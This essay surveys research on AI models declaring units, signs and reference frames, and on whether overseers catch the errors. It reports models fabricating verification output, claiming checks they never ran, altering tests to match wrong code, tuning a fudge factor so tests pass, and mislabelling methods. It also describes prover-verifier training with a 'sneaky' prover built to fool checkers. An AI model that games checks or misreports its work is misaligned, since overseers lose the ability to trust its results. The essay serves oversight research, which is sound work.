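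Agreement between the artifact and the declared frame isn't enough, because the model could choose whichever frame made the problem easiest and declare it truthfully. The reward also has to depend on whether the declared frame matches the required one. A correct answer in the wrong frame, honestly labeled, should probably receive a small reward, since an overseer can convert it but would be misled by a false label. If it received no reward, the same as a falsely labeled answer, the model would have no incentive to label its answer honestly when it has used the wrong frame. Nearly full reward would leave the model little incentive to use the frame the user asked for.

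The program should also require a value for every field that matters. A declaration that omits the sign convention can't contradict the artifact on that point, so a reward that only penalized contradictions would teach the model to declare as little as possible.

When the artifact is code, the program can run it on cases that the model hasn't seen, chosen so that different frames give different results. To check a baseline, the program has to rerun the comparison method.

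All of this requires a reference answer, which training problems often have but real tasks usually lack. Without one, a program can check only whether the artifact is consistent with itself and with its declaration.

### Two Fourier transforms in one proof

The strictest way to check an artifact against its conventions is to write it as a formal proof. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to construct one of the simplest quantum field theories, that of particles that don't interact, and to prove that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. They wrote the basic definitions by hand, and AI coding agents wrote much of the rest.

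The proof by Douglas and colleagues uses two definitions of the Fourier transform. The one common in physics measures frequency in radians, and the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, measures it in complete cycles, so the frequencies differ by a factor of 2π. The researchers used both on purpose because each made some theorems easier to prove. Software that locks conventions would have made them choose one. They report that mixing the definitions caused no trouble, since Lean catches the mistake if someone uses the wrong one.

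It can do this because it treats the two transforms as different functions. Parseval's theorem, for example, relates the total of a function's squared values to the total for its transform. In Mathlib's convention the two totals are equal. In the physics convention, with four dimensions, the second total has to be divided by (2π)⁴, or about 1,559, to equal the first. If someone applies Mathlib's version of the theorem to the physics transform, Lean will reject the step. To continue, the author has to prove how the two transforms are related, and the missing factor appears in that proof.

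A missing factor of 2π, which can go unnoticed in ordinary signal-processing code, therefore stops the proof in Lean. The definition serves as the declaration, and every proof step that depends on it must use the same convention.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

A proof checker can't determine whether the definitions are the ones its users wanted. Douglas and colleagues explain that it can certify that conclusions follow from assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the assumptions are right and whether the conclusions answer their question. Lean ensures that the used frame matches the declared one, but it can't check whether the declared frame matches the required one.

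Several times the team discovered that their own definitions were wrong, including their first versions of the axioms. One error concerned the covariance, which describes how strongly the field's values at two points are related. They had defined it with a Fourier integral that physicists use routinely. But the integral converges only if one adds its parts in a suitable order, and Mathlib gives the value zero to integrals that don't converge absolutely. The definition could therefore have described a field whose values at different points were unrelated. Ron Nissim, a mathematician who joined the project later, noticed the problem, and the team switched to a formula that avoids it.

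The AI agents sometimes made subtler substitutions. They might take a result about matrices of complex numbers and apply it to matrices in a Grassmann algebra, where swapping two factors can reverse the sign of their product. Douglas and colleagues found such slips hard to spot by reading, especially when the code still compiled. Asking a language model to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language didn't reliably reveal them.

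A better method was to use each new definition to prove a small additional fact. One such test was usually enough to expose a hidden mistake. For a Fourier transform, a suitable fact is that the bell-shaped curve exp(−πx²) is its own transform. This is true in Mathlib's convention and false in the physics one, so trying to prove it would show which convention a definition follows. Whoever chooses the fact has to know in advance what the right definition would give.

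## When the declaration is not followed, or repeats the error

Lean rejects a proof step that departs from the stated definitions, but most technical work has no such safeguard, so a model can state one convention and use another. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), a Harvard physicist, describes an example. He spent two weeks in December 2025 supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, through text prompts alone, on a calculation for a research paper about the debris from particle collisions. When the project's conventions weren't the standard ones, the model kept reverting to textbook defaults, even after he had made it write the project's conventions down.

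*Agentic Diagrammatica* offers a theoretical explanation, not based on measurement, for why a model may not follow written conventions. The conventions help the model settle what to calculate, but it still has to apply the right one every time it writes a sign or a factor, and each time it may instead write whatever is most common in its training data. Adding more reference material doesn't remove this risk, and in a very long context the model may have more trouble finding the relevant line.

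A declaration does harm when it states the required convention but the work uses another. Suppose a project studies the strong nuclear force, and its equations multiply a coupling constant, g, by a set of matrices. The project makes the matrices √2 times larger than in most textbooks and g √2 times smaller, which is allowed because only the product has physical meaning. A model states this convention correctly and uses the project's smaller g, but combines it with the textbook matrices. A reaction rate proportional to g⁴ will then come out at a quarter of its correct value. The result still has the right dimensions, and the stated convention is the required one. Without the statement, a careful reviewer might have recalculated a factor to find out which convention the model had used.

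Schwartz doesn't say how often the model reverted, and newer models are much stronger than Opus 4.5. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on problems from current research in theoretical physics, describes them as excellent problem solvers but cautions that this doesn't make them equally good at independent research. A long project also gives a model many more chances to drop a convention.

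### Labels that don't match the calculation

Programs let readers compare a model's words with what it calculated. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to solve 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere, then ran the programs to get the answers. They also altered one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method would give a wrong answer.

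One altered problem involved calculating a typical speed of rising air in the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere. The usual formula requires the heat flow at the ground, but the problem gave the average over the whole layer, which was half as large. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly labeled the number "layer-averaged" in a comment, then used it in the formula as if it were the ground value. The speed depends on the cube root of the heat flow, so the program returned 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s. Both heat flows have the same unit, so a units check would not have caught the error. A reviewer who read only the comment would also have missed it, because the label was correct.

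In another problem, models had to calculate how fast a column of air would be turning after it spread out, measured in a frame that doesn't rotate with the Earth. The correct answer was 1.82 m/s, but four of 27 runs gave −5.47 m/s, the speed relative to the ground. This evidence is weaker because Ran and colleagues don't have full transcripts showing which frame the models stated.

The most frequent mislabeling occurred in a problem about the smell from a factory chimney, where models were supposed to use Turner's coefficients, which describe how quickly a plume spreads. In 23 responses, the models used equations from a different scheme, by Briggs, and in 21 of those they labeled the equations as Turner's. The effect on the answer was modest, since the smell would carry 0.47 km by one set of equations and 0.54 km by the other. Ran and colleagues left this problem out of their estimate of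 what models can't do because published formulas fit the same charts differently. But the label was still wrong, and a reader who repeated the work with a standard fit to Turner's charts would get a different distance.

A few models invented evidence that they had checked their work. ClimateGPT-70B, a model adapted for climate science, printed two apparently separate calculations that both gave 0.05. Its own program returned 0.23, and the right answer was 1.29. In another case its program correctly returned 0.000005, but the model gave an answer of 1.5 million and printed the verdict of a grading program that didn't exist. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten such records, eight from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen3.6 27B. They found none from frontier models, but they searched for particular wording and could have missed subtler cases. In Schwartz's longer project, Opus 4.5 did write "verified"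 without having checked, and it produced verification documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. A model's declaration that it has checked its units or signs should therefore be given no weight without a record of a program running the check.

The altered problems also give some idea of how often models fall back on a familiar method. One alteration changed "east wind", which blows from the east, to "eastward wind", which blows toward it, and 8 of 27 runs gave the answer with the old sign. The weakest model failed 36% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%, so the tendency is much rarer in strong models, at least on short problems.

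### Noticing a fault and reporting success

A model can also give a false label after noticing a flaw in the problem. Yang and Wang found 11 replies in which the model had repaired a mechanics problem but reported it as "solved". The reply format may have been partly responsible, because it offered only "solved" and "cannot solve", and neither describes a problem that the model has repaired and then solved.

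In the retest, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and solved all 30 valid ones, up from 28. The older Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 valid ones, down from 24. A schema for declaring frames should likewise let the model record that it used a frame other than the requested one, or that the task is self-contradictory.

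Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't explain the later drop to 12. A developer who measures how often a model's statements are accurate should therefore repeat the measurement, especially after the provider updates the model.

### Tests that share the program's mistake

Even a model that tests its work honestly may base the tests on the same misunderstanding as the work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models wrote programs for 17 tasks and could run and revise them before submitting. Of 926 submitted programs, 249 failed the researchers' tests. The researchers then had language models classify the weaknesses in the six models' own checks,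 allowing more than one weakness per failure.

| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on generic consistency checks | 70.3% |
| The tests shared an error or unchecked assumption with the program | 28.5% |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |

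Generic consistency checks test for properties that a correct program must have but many wrong programs also have. GLM-5.2, for example, confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that moving a whole object didn't deform it, and concluded that its program was right. But the program failed when the pieces of the structure had irregular shapes. The checks couldn't detect this error, just as measuring the slope of one half of the Laufenburg bridge couldn't detect the error there.

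In one of the cases with a shared error, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the researchers' five checks. In another task, Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected stress in a test with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output.

If Kimi K3 had stated the definition it used for the material property, a reader could have compared it with the task and seen the mistake. But a program that checked the code only against that statement would have missed the mistake, because the two would have matched.

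These percentages describe failed programs only, and Hamdi and colleagues didn't count how many of the failures were frame errors. The classification is also uncertain, because the three models that judged each failure separately fully agreed on only 104 of the 249. A fourth model decided the rest.

### Comparison with a trusted program

Comparing a model's results with those of a program that experts already trust provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's understanding. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes supervising Anthropic's Claude Code for 12 working days while it built CLAX-PT, which predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could test every function against CLASS-PT, an established program that calculates the same quantities.

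Nguyen documented 15 problems that arose during the work. The agent resolved ten without help by comparing its numbers with those from CLASS-PT. Some were convention errors, such as storing a matrix row by row when a library expected it column by column.

Another error involved units. Cosmologists often measure distances in a unit that depends on h, a number (about 0.67) describing how fast the universe is expanding, so volumes carry a factor of h³, or about 0.30. The agent's code multiplied some results by an extra h³. This changed the height of the curves but not their shape, so comparing shapes couldn't reveal the error. Nguyen reports speeding up the repair by noticing that the magnitude was wrong, but a table in the paper's appendix credits the agent alone. The development log didn't record who had suggested each fix.

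Agreement with CLASS-PT did not always mean the work was correct. Late in the project, two of the nine outputs were still 1–2% off. The agent added a multiplier to one formula, tried many values, and found that 0.27 brought all nine within 1%, so every test passed. The project's written rules prohibited "fudge factors", but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary free parameter, so this was another written rule that didn't prevent what it prohibited.

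Nguyen asked what the 0.27 corresponded to in the theory, and it didn't correspond to anything. Setting it to zero pushed some errors above 1%, which showed that it was compensating for a defect elsewhere in the code. The code had assumed that a certain pattern in the positions of galaxies is blurred equally in every direction, but the galaxies' own motions blur it more along the line of sight. Correcting this took three lines of code and didn't require a tuned number. The 0.27 fitted one set of assumptions about the universe and would have given wrong predictions for others.

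This was one project with one supervisor, who also wrote the account. A similar project suggests that the supervisor need not be a specialist if there is a reference program to check against. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang, a subject outside the author's main field. The agent had trouble with conventions for choosing coordinates, and for a while it tested only one set of inputs. Its program still matched the reference to within 1% across the main outputs, though not in every regime.

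### Whether a reference makes declarations unnecessary

A trusted reference can catch many of the errors that a declaration is meant to expose. If the reference gives 1,000 where the new program gives 300, something is wrong, however the two outputs are labelled. A declaration then mainly speeds up the diagnosis, because an overseer who knows that one program uses distances that depend on h will quickly suspect that the factor of 0.3 is h³.

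The reference has its own frame, though, and a fair comparison requires knowing it. That frame may also differ from the one the user needs. If a user's data are in ordinary megaparsecs and the reference uses the unit that depends on h, a new program can match the reference exactly and still give the user wrong results, unless the program labels its output and the user reads the label.

New results usually have no complete reference to be checked against, so only partial checks, such as limiting cases, are available. Schwartz had to tell Opus 4.5 which of these checks to make, and each one revealed mistakes. The most serious was in the formula the whole paper depended on, which the model had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem, even though he had deliberately chosen a calculation he could do himself.

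Without a reference, an overseer depends more on the declaration to know what the numbers mean and has fewer ways to check whether it is true. Whether declarations help overall then depends on how often AI systems make them honestly.

### How many declarations must be honest

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of a model's frame errors without declarations. With declarations, they catch 80% of the errors where the declaration names the wrong frame that the work used, because they can see the mistake. But they catch only 10% of the errors where the declaration names the right frame and the work uses another, because the declaration reassures them. These numbers are invented to show how the outcome depends on whether declarations match the work.

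| Honestly declared | Hidden | Honest errors caught | Hidden errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 56 | 3 | 59 |
| 30 | 70 | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 10 | 90 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If h of the 100 errors are honestly declared, reviewers catch 0.8h + 0.1(100 − h) errors in total, or 10 + 0.7h. When h is below about 29, this is fewer than the 30 they would catch if the model declared nothing.

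All of the harm comes from reviewers checking less carefully. If they examined the artifact as carefully as before and still caught 30% of the hidden errors, the total would be 30 + 0.5h, which is never below 30. The example also leaves out any errors that a declaration prevents by making the model consider its frame before it starts.

The share of honest responses probably varies with the task. Zhang and Coston left the baseline open in their prompts, and the newest models often warned, without being asked, when their method was unsuitable. They rarely gave misleading answers. The chimney problem specified which coefficients to use, and 21 of the 23 responses that used Briggs's equations attributed them to Turner. The models and tasks differed, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a prompt that names the required frame gives the model a label to copy.

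### Frames set by the overseer

Because of that possibility, the overseer can only partly solve the problem by choosing the frame and putting it in the prompt. The model should then make fewer frame errors, but its declaration will nearly always repeat the prompt, so almost every remaining error will be hidden, as in the last row of the table. The overseer learns almost nothing new from the declaration and must test the artifact to find out whether the model followed it. GeoContra checks map programs this way.

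AI systems also don't always follow instructions. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks with software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final response but broke an instruction. The instructions covered things like formatting and when to ask the user a question, not units or coordinates. For some tasks, people kept adding instructions until a reference model failed, so the figure may be higher than in ordinary use.

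### Independent second derivations

Another remedy is to have a second model do the work separately and compare the results. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system that combines several attempts at each problem from a physics olympiad. In five attempts at one question, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a minus sign that turned a force pushing a mass away from the center into one pulling it back. Whenever the system combined a solution that had this error with one that had the right sign, the new solution had the right sign.

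Checking answers against each other requires at least one correct answer, and models often make the same mistake. Ran and colleagues collected 48 answers to a question about how the Earth's rotation affects gravity. Only 8 were correct, while 27 gave the same wrong value, half the correct one, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. This caught many errors, but sometimes all three models missed the same terms. None could correctly apply MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinite terms from a calculation. The convention also removes a constant containing log(4π), and the models couldn't work out why a log(4π) was left over.

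The second model is more independent if it doesn't see the first one's reasoning. Hamdi and colleagues tried this by having one model write the program and another test it. The tester saw the task and could run the program but couldn't read its code, and only the tester could approve the final version. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct. Working alone, with one attempt and no chance to run code, Astra got 70 right and Fable 74. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from running the code rather than from having a separate tester.

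An overseer can also ask for the two derivations in different frames. Suppose one model must report the cantilever's deflection with up as positive and another with down as positive. The answers should be −0.83 mm and 0.83 mm. If both models revert to the same default and report −0.83 mm, the overseer can tell from the matching signs that one of them ignored its instructions. This wouldn't help if both had misunderstood the task in the same way, for instance by using the formula for a beam supported at both ends.

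### Frames enforced in code

Software can also take the choice of convention away from the model. Just asking for a program instead of a written answer may help a little. One of Ran and colleagues' problems needed a minus sign because moisture flows from wetter air to drier air. The minus sign appeared in 6 of 18 written answers and 14 of 18 programs. In a written answer, a model can state the formula and then report only the size of the result, whereas a program returns whatever its formula gives. But a model can also omit the sign from the code, as Qwen3.6 27B did after writing the correct formula in a comment and adding that it would take the magnitude.

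*Agentic Diagrammatica* has a trusted program do the algebra instead of the agent. The agent fills in a short form that specifies the particles, their masses and spins, and how they interact, and the program does the calculation with one fixed set of conventions. So the agent can't declare one metric signature and use another within that calculation, and a physicist can check a few fields instead of pages of code.

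The form can still describe the wrong process, and the fixed conventions, like those that MTF locks, may not suit the user. An agent could combine a correct result from the tool with a textbook formula that uses other conventions. The tool can do only the calculations its designers planned for, and its exact results cover only the simplest level of approximation. Giving the agent the same conventions as reading material would let it attempt any calculation, but would make errors less likely rather than prevent them.

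## Whether human reviewers notice

The form in *Agentic Diagrammatica* leaves a physicist only a few fields to check, but the physicist still has to read them and compare them with the task. Premise 6 is that overseers do this. None of the studies described here tested that premise directly, by giving people technical work from an AI system with and without a declared frame and counting the errors they caught. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read labels in programs, worked out the units of variables, or judged answers that came with explanations.

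### Reading type annotations

A type annotation is a label in a program that states what kind of value a variable holds. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, a programmer can write "count: number", but the program also works without the label. In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) used an eye tracker to find out whether programmers look at these labels. They recruited 26 people, mostly undergraduates, and analyzed data from 22. Each participant described what four programs did and then looked for a bug in four others. For each program, some participants saw annotations and others did not.

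Participants looked no more often at the lines that could hold annotations when annotations were present, and they rarely went back to those lines. Their answers were no better with annotations. They described the program correctly in 28 of 44 cases both with and without annotations, and they found the faulty line in 9 of 44 cases with annotations and 12 of 44 without.

The result for bugs is weak evidence, because two of the four bugs were so hard that only one of 44 attempts found the right line. Annotations could hardly have lowered that success rate, and a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The researchers also analyzed looks at whole lines rather than single words, so a glance at a variable's name counted the same as a glance at its annotation. Still, 23 participants said that annotations helped them understand code, so reviewers who say declarations are useful may not be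 reading them much.

Earlier experiments found benefits from type annotations. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) timed programmers working in Java, which checks type annotations, and in Groovy, used as a version of Java without them. Annotations saved time when programmers had to use unfamiliar code that had no other documentation, and when they had to fix type errors. They made no significant difference to the time spent fixing semantic errors, where the types are consistent but the program does the wrong thing. Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues (2014) found that annotations helped more when programmers also had written documentation, so documentation doesn't seem to make annotations redundant.

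The difference probably lies in the tasks. The Java programmers had to write code that passed a set of tests, which required knowing what kind of object each function needed. Annotations were the quickest way to find out, and programmers without them switched between files more often. Flint's participants only had to read a program and give an answer, and they could often guess a variable's type from its name.

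Someone who reviews an AI system's work is in a similar position to Flint's participants, because they can approve a drawing without reading its list of units. A program that compares the labels with the code doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention. Hanenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Prechelt and Tichy in which 34 programmers used two versions of C. Both versions had annotations and documentation, but only one checked the annotations when a program called a function. The checking saved time on one of the two tasks.

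### Working out the units of a variable

If nobody declares the units, a reviewer has to infer them. Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, measured how well people do this. They showed short pieces of robot code to 71 programmers recruited online and asked them to choose the unit of a highlighted variable from 21 options. Some questions came with a suggested answer, right or wrong, and a warning that it might be incorrect. The researchers later sorted the questions by how many people had answered them correctly without a suggestion.

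| Suggestion | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% correct | 89% | 51% | 17% |
| Correct | 73% | 82% | 77% | 50% |
| Wrong | 28% | 36% | 28% | 23% |

Without a suggestion, a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. At that rate, a reviewer would need nearly two hours to work out the units of 50 variables, and would get about half of them wrong. People can't reliably recover a program's units just by reading it, which is a good argument for requiring the units to be declared.

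The bottom row is a reason for caution, because a false declaration is like a wrong suggestion, and wrong suggestions cut accuracy almost in half despite the warning. In this condition, 98 of 137 answers were wrong, and 30 of those matched the suggestion. Without any suggestion, about 67 would have been wrong, so copying the suggestion could account for nearly all of the increase.

Ore and colleagues advise developers of annotation tools to suggest a unit only when the tool is more than 50% confident, because a wrong suggestion does about as much harm as a correct one does good. That threshold suits someone who wants as many correct labels as possible. But a reviewer has to catch wrong labels, and people did much worse when given a wrong suggestion than when given none.

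Real reviewers could do better or worse than these participants. Three-quarters of the participants had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems, although those with more experience were not significantly more accurate. None had written the code. The wrong suggestions were random units from the list, so many must have been implausible, whereas a model that mislabels pound-force-seconds as newton-seconds makes a much more believable mistake.

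A follow-up with 97 developers, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, found that showing three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit and avoided the harm. Review software could likewise list a declared unit among plausible alternatives, such as N·s, lbf·s and kgf·s, and ask the reviewer to choose.

### Explanations that persuade

Language models often give reasons for their answers, which can make wrong answers more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions and showed each person eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

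| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but of right answers by nearly 14. Summaries of the reasoning and two-sided arguments both led people to accept more right answers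 and fewer wrong ones than when they saw no explanation. False trust, by the researchers' own measure, was highest when people saw no explanation.

The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven answers and could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

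More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

A declaration gives no reasons to believe the answer, so it may be less persuasive than these explanations. But a neat list of units, axes and baselines can look like evidence of careful work, as a completed reporting checklist can when nobody compares it with the manuscript. A simple precaution would be to have the model add the best reason to doubt its choice of frame. For the cantilever, it might write, "The task may call for the deflection from the unbent shape, which would add 0.20 mm."

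### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a program that calls a film review positive may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the user still has to read the review to know whether the program is right.

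Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies, asking whether a person with an AI system did better than either one alone. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the combination did better. In 21 of the other 24 it did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the studies' published results when they did so.

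A declaration passes their test for one of the two comparisons an overseer has to make, because comparing a declared unit with the task takes far less time than working out the unit from the code. The declaration doesn't make it easier to verify that the numbers really are in that unit, just as saying that the maze has a way through doesn't make it easier to find one. A known point that the reviewer can run through the model's code does help with this second comparison, much as a drawn path helps someone check that the maze can be solved.

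A version of the maze example resembles the problem of baselines. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit shows only that the user can reach it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. Similarly, a speed-up over one baseline can be easy to confirm even if that baseline is weak. A model that reported its speed-up against several baselines would give the reviewer more evidence, although it could still leave out the strongest baseline.

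Reviewers also need some knowledge to check what a model declares. A reviewer who doesn't know which height system a building site uses can't check whether the model used the right one, however clearly the model states it.

### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write work that others find easy to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained two models against each other:

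1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

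The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution, including those a prover wrote to fool it (soundness).

The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get right answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before the training, and the model solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, about 60% compared with 80%. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training continued, although this comes from a pilot study the researchers describe as flawed.

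Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One is trained only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to judge.

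Translation has a particular weakness with reference frames. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. A translation could clearly state a sign convention that the solver never used and still count as faithful because it kept the final number.

More capable models don't necessarily show work that weaker ones can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether two small models could finish solutions begun by 12 larger ones. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the small models. High accuracy didn't always go with a low rank, however, since Kimi K2 Thinking tied for third in accuracy and ranked first for helping. The study also didn't test whether people could find errors in the solutions.

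This training did not cover reference frames, but the game could be adapted to them. Developers could reward the sneaky role for artifacts that declare the required frame but use a different one, so that verifiers would practice on the frame errors that a declaration hides.

### Making reviewers compare

If reviewers tend to skip the comparison or accept the label they see, software may help by changing what they see first. For *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) began by watching five graduate students use a chatbot that answered questions about food. The chatbot drew on a database of scientific findings and showed the relevant records beside its answer. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for records that matched it. One student skipped the check whenever the answer was what they had expected.

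The team then built VArify, which shows a summary of the evidence and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed it. A user can tick the box without reading anything. Six people with experience in food science tried it, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether VArify helped them catch more errors.

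#### Asking for the required frame first

A question that needs an answer is harder to skip. Before showing the model's declaration for the cantilever, review software could ask the reviewer which unit the deflection should be in, which direction is positive, and what position it is measured from. If the reviewer answers "millimeters, up, the beam under its own weight" and the model's declaration gives the unbent beam as the baseline, the software can report the disagreement. A reviewer who had seen "unbent beam" first might have thought it reasonable and moved on. The best reason to expect the order to matter is the effect of wrong suggestions on Ore's programmers, although they were labeling variables, not deciding whether to accept finished work.

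Fok and Weld note that designs like this, which researchers call cognitive forcing, demand more effort and can make people slower and less satisfied. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of misstating each of six fields, independently, the software will report at least one false disagreement for 26% of correct declarations. At 20% per field, it will do so for 74%. Some of these disagreements will usefully reveal that the task was ambiguous, but reviewers who see too many will learn to dismiss them.

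It therefore makes sense to ask about as few fields as possible. For units, the Fortran tool CamFort can already identify which variables a person has to label. Orchard and colleagues explain that it writes the program's unit rules as a system of equations and solves them to find the variables they leave undetermined. Signs and baselines have no equivalent method, so someone would have to choose those fields by hand.

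#### Showing only mismatches

If the required frame is already in a contract, a program can compare it with the declared frame and show the reviewer only the differences. A reviewer is less likely to miss a mismatch shown on a single line, such as "required: up is positive; declared: down is positive", than one in a list of twelve fields that mostly agree.

The drawback is that an empty screen is ambiguous. The frame may be right, the declaration may have copied the requirement while the artifact used something else, or nobody may have specified that field. The display should therefore distinguish fields that a program has tested against the artifact from those where it has only compared two labels. For the cantilever, it might report that the sign of the deflection passed a test with a downward load and that the baseline is untested.

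#### A direct test

Researchers could test these designs by giving reviewers a mix of correct artifacts and ones with frame errors. One group would see no declaration, another would see the declaration beside the artifact, a third would state the required frame first, and a fourth would see only mismatches. Some of the faulty artifacts should have declarations that accurately report the wrong frame, and others should have declarations that falsely claim the required one, because a design may help reviewers catch one kind of error but make them worse at catching the other. The researchers would also have to count the correct artifacts each group rejected, since a group that rejected everything would catch every error.

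Such a study would need to be fairly large. If reviewers normally catch 30% of frame errors, detecting an improvement to 40% would take about 350 independent judgments of faulty artifacts in each group. Each of Palod's groups judged fewer than a third as many wrong answers.
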